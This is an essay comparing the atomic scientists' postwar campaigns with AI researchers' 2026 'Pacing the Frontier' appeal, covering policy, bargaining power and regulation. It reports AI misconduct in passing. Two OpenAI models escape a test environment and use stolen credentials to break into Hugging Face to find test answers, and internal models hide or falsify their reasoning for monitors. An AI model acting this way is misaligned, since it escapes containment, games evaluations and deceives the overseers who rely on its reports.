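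The fight over missile defence in the late 1960s went similarly. In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy a system that his own science advisers had told him would be easy to defeat. The Defense Department then chose to put the interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads, in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and other large cities, and residents protested. According to von Hippel, these protests got members of Congress interested, and the article by Bethe and his fellow adviser Richard Garwin then gave them a technical case they could follow, using the same arguments Johnson had overruled when they came only from his advisers. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only because the vice president broke a tie, and the Nixon administration decided to bargain the system away.

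### Why international control failed

The scientists influenced what the United States offered on international control, but they had no comparable influence in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe write that domestic pressure made Truman commit to the principle before Byrnes had tried to get Soviet concessions in return, and that Oppenheimer put many of the movement's ideas into the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

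Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was the order of the Baruch Plan's stages. The first stage was a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would have given up nothing equivalent. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that his government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

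Inspection was a deeper problem. The Americans needed enough access to be sure nobody was building bombs in secret, but that much access would also have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and so what to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival.

Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to overcome this. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself fully to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials believed Groves when he told them their monopoly would last many years, and secrecy rules made it hard for people who knew better to argue with him.

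The scientists made mistakes of their own. Lobbying on the domestic law divided them and took time and energy they might have spent studying the American plan. Oppenheimer's report relied on "denaturing", mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. Soon after the report came out, other scientists correctly criticised this as impractical. When Truman appointed Baruch with power to rewrite the proposal, the scientists were unhappy but had no effective answer. The diplomat George Kennan met some of them that summer and reported that they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" about politics.

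Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. They think an agreement would have required a very different history, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, or perhaps Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. They studied a single case and relied mostly on American history because there is less research on the Soviet side, but Gromyko's recollection also supports their conclusion. If they are right, a better campaign would not have saved the plan, so its failure doesn't prove that the scientists campaigned badly.

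### Racing on a false belief

Some writers on AI forums worry more that scientists will influence governments and make things worse than that they will have no influence. Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. These writers argue that the scientists, by calling for the American project and then working on it, brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier than necessary, perhaps by a decade. In the late 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank, were similarly convinced that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but American intelligence concluded in 1961 that it had four. The writers advise AI researchers to make sure that a rival is really racing before they join in, to be wary of secrecy, which helped both errors persist, and not to give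 up their power as experts too easily.

One reader objected to the last piece of advice, arguing that the atomic scientists had not given up any power but had used it very effectively for the wrong goal. The reply was that scientists can also use their power by leaving, and that only Rotblat left the project once it was clear there was no German bomb to deter. The objection seems right about the start of the project, and the reply about its last year.

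Ord argues that the original decision to race Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew, and that the threat still looks serious in hindsight. The German government backed its programme earlier than the Americans backed theirs, and it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. In April 1942 German physicists showed that their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail, but he could not have known that in 1939.

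Einstein's letter may also have mattered less than both his admirers and his critics assume. The committee that Roosevelt set up in response authorised $6,000 for research and did little else. The American programme began to grow quickly two years later, after a British report convinced Vannevar Bush that a bomb was feasible and he took the report to Roosevelt. British scientists deserve more of the credit or blame than Einstein does, and they too needed an official with access to the president.

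This is an argument about what scientists should campaign for. The founders of FAS were trying to prevent an arms race, and nobody accuses them of starting one.

### Campaigning by fear

The atomic scientists warned Americans that another war could destroy their cities, and critics of later anti-nuclear campaigns have argued that such warnings backfire. *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained that activists' shock tactics had numbed many people when everyone ought to be working to prevent nuclear war. It recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and giving people something to do.

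Frightened people may become numb, or they may choose a different remedy from the one the campaigners have in mind. In surveys in September 1945, about 90 per cent of Americans thought that their country could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, much as the scientists had been telling them, yet about 70 per cent did not want to share it. After the spy stories of February 1946, many people became more afraid of losing the secret than of an arms race, and support for both civilian and international control fell. Some of the movement's own tactics can't have helped. Szilard and others argued that the government's official account of the Manhattan Project, which Groves had approved, gave useful information to the Soviets, even though they also maintained that there was no secret to keep. Zaidi and Dafoe say that they made this argument to discredit the Army's management.

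The historian Paul Boyer (1998) describes a later example in *Fallout*. Ronald Reagan undercut the freeze movement in 1983 by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield. He offered protection to people the campaigners had hoped to persuade to support stopping the arms race.

But Boyer also gives fear much of the credit for a success, the 1963 treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. In the 1950s scientists and journalists publicised the radioactive fallout from bomb tests, including strontium-90, which can cause cancer and was getting into milk and children's teeth. Activist groups mobilised the resulting alarm, which Boyer thinks played "a crucial role" in the pressure that led to the treaty. Scientists did much of this work. Linus Pauling and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing in 1957, and volunteers in St Louis gathered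 320,000 baby teeth to measure the contamination.

Fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty, but so did the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments. Fallout was already reaching people's homes, and scientists could measure it. Moving the tests underground was an obvious remedy that did not require either side to give up its weapons. By contrast, the international control of atomic energy proposed in 1946 was a complicated answer to a danger that lay in the future.

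### What dissent cost

The scientists' political work also put their careers at risk. From 1947, according to Drueding, people who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes found it increasingly hard to get the security clearances their jobs required. By then the movement had begun to police itself. In the summer of 1946 its public education committee dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher, and Drueding concludes from FBI documents that the purpose was to remove any possible communist influence. In internal memos, the movement told members to keep their political opinions separate from scientific facts, as its critics had been demanding since 1945.

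The best-known members attracted the most public attacks. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". No proceeding ever found him guilty of anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. The Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under a law against unauthorised negotiation with foreign governments, because he had published an open letter to Stalin. The FBI opened an investigation of Einstein in 1950 and gathered more than 1,500 pages on him. The FBI's files on FAS also grew. The organisation declined until the mathematician Jeremy Stone revived it in 1970.

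Staying inside government, as Oppenheimer had done, was no safer. The New York Review of Books notes that the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in 1947 even though his wife and brother had once belonged to the Communist Party. He then advised against developing the hydrogen bomb and made powerful enemies. In 1954 the commission, the civilian body that FAS's founders had campaigned for, permanently revoked his clearance after what Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls a humiliating show trial. His past associations counted against him at the hearing, but they had not disqualified him seven years earlier, so his advice on the hydrogen bomb probably hurt him more.

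These penalties were specific to their period, and even then they did not always silence people. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and asked whether communists had helped with his petition against nuclear testing. Three years later, a test ban came into force and he received the Nobel Peace Prize. Bethe and Garwin were senior government advisers when they argued against missile defence in print.

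These men were all famous, but most members of the movement were not. After the war, Groves looked for wrongdoing he could punish Szilard for, and even wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser for help. He found nothing, and the Nuclear Museum judges that Szilard came through "relatively unscathed", though with little influence on nuclear policy. Many signers of Szilard's petition were junior staff, and according to Ord, Groves fired a large number of them.

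## How far AI researchers' position resembles that of 1945

The atomic scientists' results can guide AI researchers only if the two groups' positions are alike in the ways that mattered to those results. That can now be tested, because AI researchers have made a collective appeal of their own. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,290 (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*).

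### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would gain. The statement therefore asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

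The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Some signers made the nuclear comparison themselves, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who likened AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

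Most of their colleagues did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a count showing that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The count used total staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the share among researchers was probably higher. He noticed almost no signers from Elon Musk's xAI.

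A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

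OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The government was less receptive. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but in September the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). That month Amodei wrote that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, and called for stronger regulation. President Trump replied that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A week later he announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, but promised to do nothing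 that would stifle progress. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that companies worried about their own technology could simply stop (凤凰网, *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*, 2026).

Yet the same administration had already held back particular models. In June it asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two models, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The signers, however, wanted a way to slow every company at once and check that each had slowed.

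### A list of names and an organisation

FAS had members, an elected chairman, an office in Washington and a specific bill to stop, the May–Johnson bill. "Pacing the Frontier" is a single request with a list of signatories. It took a few minutes to sign and gave members of Congress nothing to vote on.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, complained that the text was too soft. He objected especially to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it implies that AI is good and needs only a little extra care. Mowshowitz agreed that the text understates the danger but thought that stronger wording would have cost signatures. He was probably right, but a request that so many people can accept commits them to very little, and some signatories might oppose any actual slowdown.

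The signers also had a different relationship with their employers. The founders of FAS opposed a bill from their wartime employer, and most of the best-connected scientists did not join them. In 2026 a chief executive signed the appeal and two companies endorsed it. Their support drew attention that junior staff could not have won alone, but it also let critics dismiss the appeal as a business manoeuvre and exposed the signers to Kratsios's reply that they should stop if they were so worried. Nobody could have said that to the atomic scientists, because the Army already had the bomb.

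The signers answer Kratsios that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it doesn't show that a company must train every model it can. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment to his signature urging the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

### When experts persuade

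Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried to work out when AI researchers' activism succeeds. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats them partly as an epistemic community, like the arms control experts behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence. He takes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which such a community is more likely to persuade:

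1. The issue is uncertain and people care about it.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
3. The issue concerns technical systems, good numbers exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts act early, or while officials still treat the issue as technical.
5. The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents.

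In 2020, Belfield thought all five broadly favoured AI researchers. His main example was the campaign against autonomous weapons, which had put the subject on the United Nations' agenda but had not won a ban. He expected the issue to become more political and the researchers' influence to shrink, though not to disappear.

People care more about AI than they did in 2020. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the issues that influenced them may not have been the ones in the statement. In a Pew survey that August, more than half of Americans were more worried than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a leading worry was losing jobs.

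The largest difference between the two cases is that AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. The atomic scientists did not have to convince anyone that their weapon worked or that it could destroy a city. AI researchers have to argue from smaller incidents that a catastrophe could happen, which weakens their position. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed specialists, but the damage was limited and the victim dealt with it. Trump could call the warnings about AI exaggerated in September 2026, while nobody could plausibly have said the same about the atomic bomb in September 1945.

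The leaders of the AI companies have better access than the young physicists who worked out of a Washington hotel. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared with Trump at the 2026 G7 summit. So far this has not won them the president's support for pacing AI. One reason is Cross's third condition, the fit with existing norms. Civilian control fit an old American tradition, whereas the signers' request conflicts with the idea of a race with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that rushing to regulate AI would lose that race. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that few governments shared the White House's view that AI should accelerate without rules, and that even Xi Jinping took a different position. That helps the signers abroad, but they addressed their request to Washington.

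The technical phase of the debate is over, much as Belfield expected. By Gage's count, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Technology investors and their allies, who mostly want light national rules, spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. AI researchers therefore have allies with far more money than FAS ever had, but they also have organised opponents, some in their own companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the network that opposes strict regulation, while OpenAI's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier".

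The atomic scientists argued bitterly over the May–Johnson bill but largely agreed on the technical facts. AI researchers agree less about how dangerous AI is. According to Soares, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, and others put it above 90. Even the lower estimates would justify precautions, but a politician who hears both sets of estimates can reasonably wonder how much anyone knows, and can find an expert to support either view.

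### Bargaining with the companies

In his other framework, Belfield treats AI researchers as workers. Their bargaining power is their ability to inflict losses on an employer who refuses to agree, and to withstand their own losses from the disagreement. It depends on the employer's products, the structure of bargaining, how much production relies on skilled staff, the supply of replacements, and the workers' willingness to act together.

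In 2020, AI researchers' only clear disadvantage in bargaining with their employers was that few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Skilled people were scarce, and companies that sold to the public had reputations to protect, which gave Google employees the leverage to succeed over Project Maven. Researchers could also use this leverage outside their own workplaces. In 2018, fifty of them boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and it soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons. The atomic scientists had less of this leverage by late 1945, since the government already had bombs and knew how to make more.

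This advantage may not last. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude already wrote most of the new code in the company's own systems, as Nolan notes. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. Belfield thought that employers might come to need less skilled staff, or that universities might train more researchers, but he did not consider that AI might do the researchers' job. A company that can automate its research can carry on without people who object, so the development that the signers fear would also take away much of their leverage.

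AI researchers who are paid partly in stock have a financial stake in their company's growth, which Manhattan Project scientists did not have in the bomb. Belfield quotes salaries of $300,000 to $500,000, partly in stock, for AI specialists with little experience. People paid this much can afford to resign, but a slowdown could make them poorer. Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, recalls a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about half. Asked why they worked there, the person replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This is one anecdote from a party, though Nielsen says he has had several milder versions of the conversation.

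The atomic scientists of 1945 were bound by secrecy rules with criminal penalties. A former AI employee who breaks a non-disclosure agreement usually risks a lawsuit, not prison, but the agreement can still keep people quiet after they leave. Employees' public statements in July 2026 were milder than what some told a reporter in November. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees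 also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The sources in Mills's report are anonymous, so nobody can tell how many people hold these views or how senior they are. If the report is accurate, many employees want more than the statement asked for and trust the executives who signed it less than the list of signatories suggests. The insiders do share one strength with the scientists of 1945, knowledge of dangerous technology that the public has not seen. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supported the July statement, made nearly the same complaint as the Chicago scientists when he said that the public cannot make democratic decisions without information about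 what the companies are doing.

### Work that is still unfinished

In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Joseph Martin and Marta Halina, two Cambridge scholars of science, argue against a crash programme to build AI. They point out that physicists had settled most of the underlying science before the Manhattan Project began, that its technical goal was clear, that the best experts had gathered in one country under military direction, that its funding was unprecedented, and that fear of a Nazi bomb made the work urgent.

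The point about money is out of date. They put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in today's dollars and saw no comparable spending on AI. The Trump administration now backs Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Rivalry with China has also created some of the urgency they thought was missing.

After the first bomb test in July 1945, everyone on the project knew that it had succeeded. AI researchers have no agreed test for general intelligence, so they may never have a comparable moment when they can all say that the danger has arrived. Organising may also be harder for them because they work for competing companies in several countries. The atomic scientists came from a few laboratories with one employer, and they formed a national federation less than three months after Hiroshima.

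The unfinished state of AI research is more of an advantage. When the atomic scientists spoke out, they had already built the bomb and could only ask others to control it. AI researchers can still influence what their companies build, insist on safety work, or refuse to take part. If they wait until the technology is as complete as the bomb was in 1945, they will have clearer evidence but less power to act on it.

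Martin and Halina accept one similarity, which is that specialists who create a technology often have little say in how governments use it, and they cite the Franck Report as an example. They prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This comparison fits AI's gradual spread through the economy, but it fits the signers' main fear less well because that fear involves AI designing its own successors, which an electrical grid cannot do.

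### Something to control

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on the fact that nobody can make an atomic bomb without uranium or plutonium, and producing enough of either takes mines and large plants. AI's nearest equivalent is the data centre, where thousands of specialised chips train and run the models. Data centres are easy to find and need a great deal of power. In November 2026 voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity.

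AI researchers can therefore point to something physical, the data centre, that many voters already want to restrict. But local bans limit construction in one place and do little to restrict which models a company may train in another. Musk joked after the vote that data centres in space were looking appealing. Trained models are also harder to contain than data centres because they are files that someone can copy and run elsewhere, whereas a country that acquired a bomb design in 1946 still had to find the uranium.

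Pachocki has proposed limiting the models themselves. In November he suggested that developers agree not to let their models' perplexity fall below a certain level until they can meet a specified safety goal, such as a better way of monitoring what models are thinking. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a more capable model. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that the usual score is not comparable between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Developers could correct for this, and Pachocki wanted to use other measurements as well. But unlike nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium, AI researchers have not yet agreed on what to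 measure.

### Congress and the president

Congress looks more promising for AI researchers than it did when they signed the July statement. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with perhaps 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Hashim expects them to pass a bill with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models, which would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act proposed by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party cannot wait until the 2028 election to act. A bill would give researchers a definite text to support, oppose or amend, which the statement lacked.

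Irwin and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the Democrats to divide over AI, because the party won with many different kinds of candidate and little agreement on policy. Even a united party would need some Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate.

President Trump's position is the main obstacle. He would have to change his mind, as Truman did over the May–Johnson bill, or both chambers would have to override his veto by two-thirds majorities, which the Democrats do not have on their own. Hashim thinks the election defeat and softer opposition from the AI companies could persuade Trump to sign. The companies' position could matter a good deal, since Trump has so far defended the industry against rules that some of its leaders say they want.
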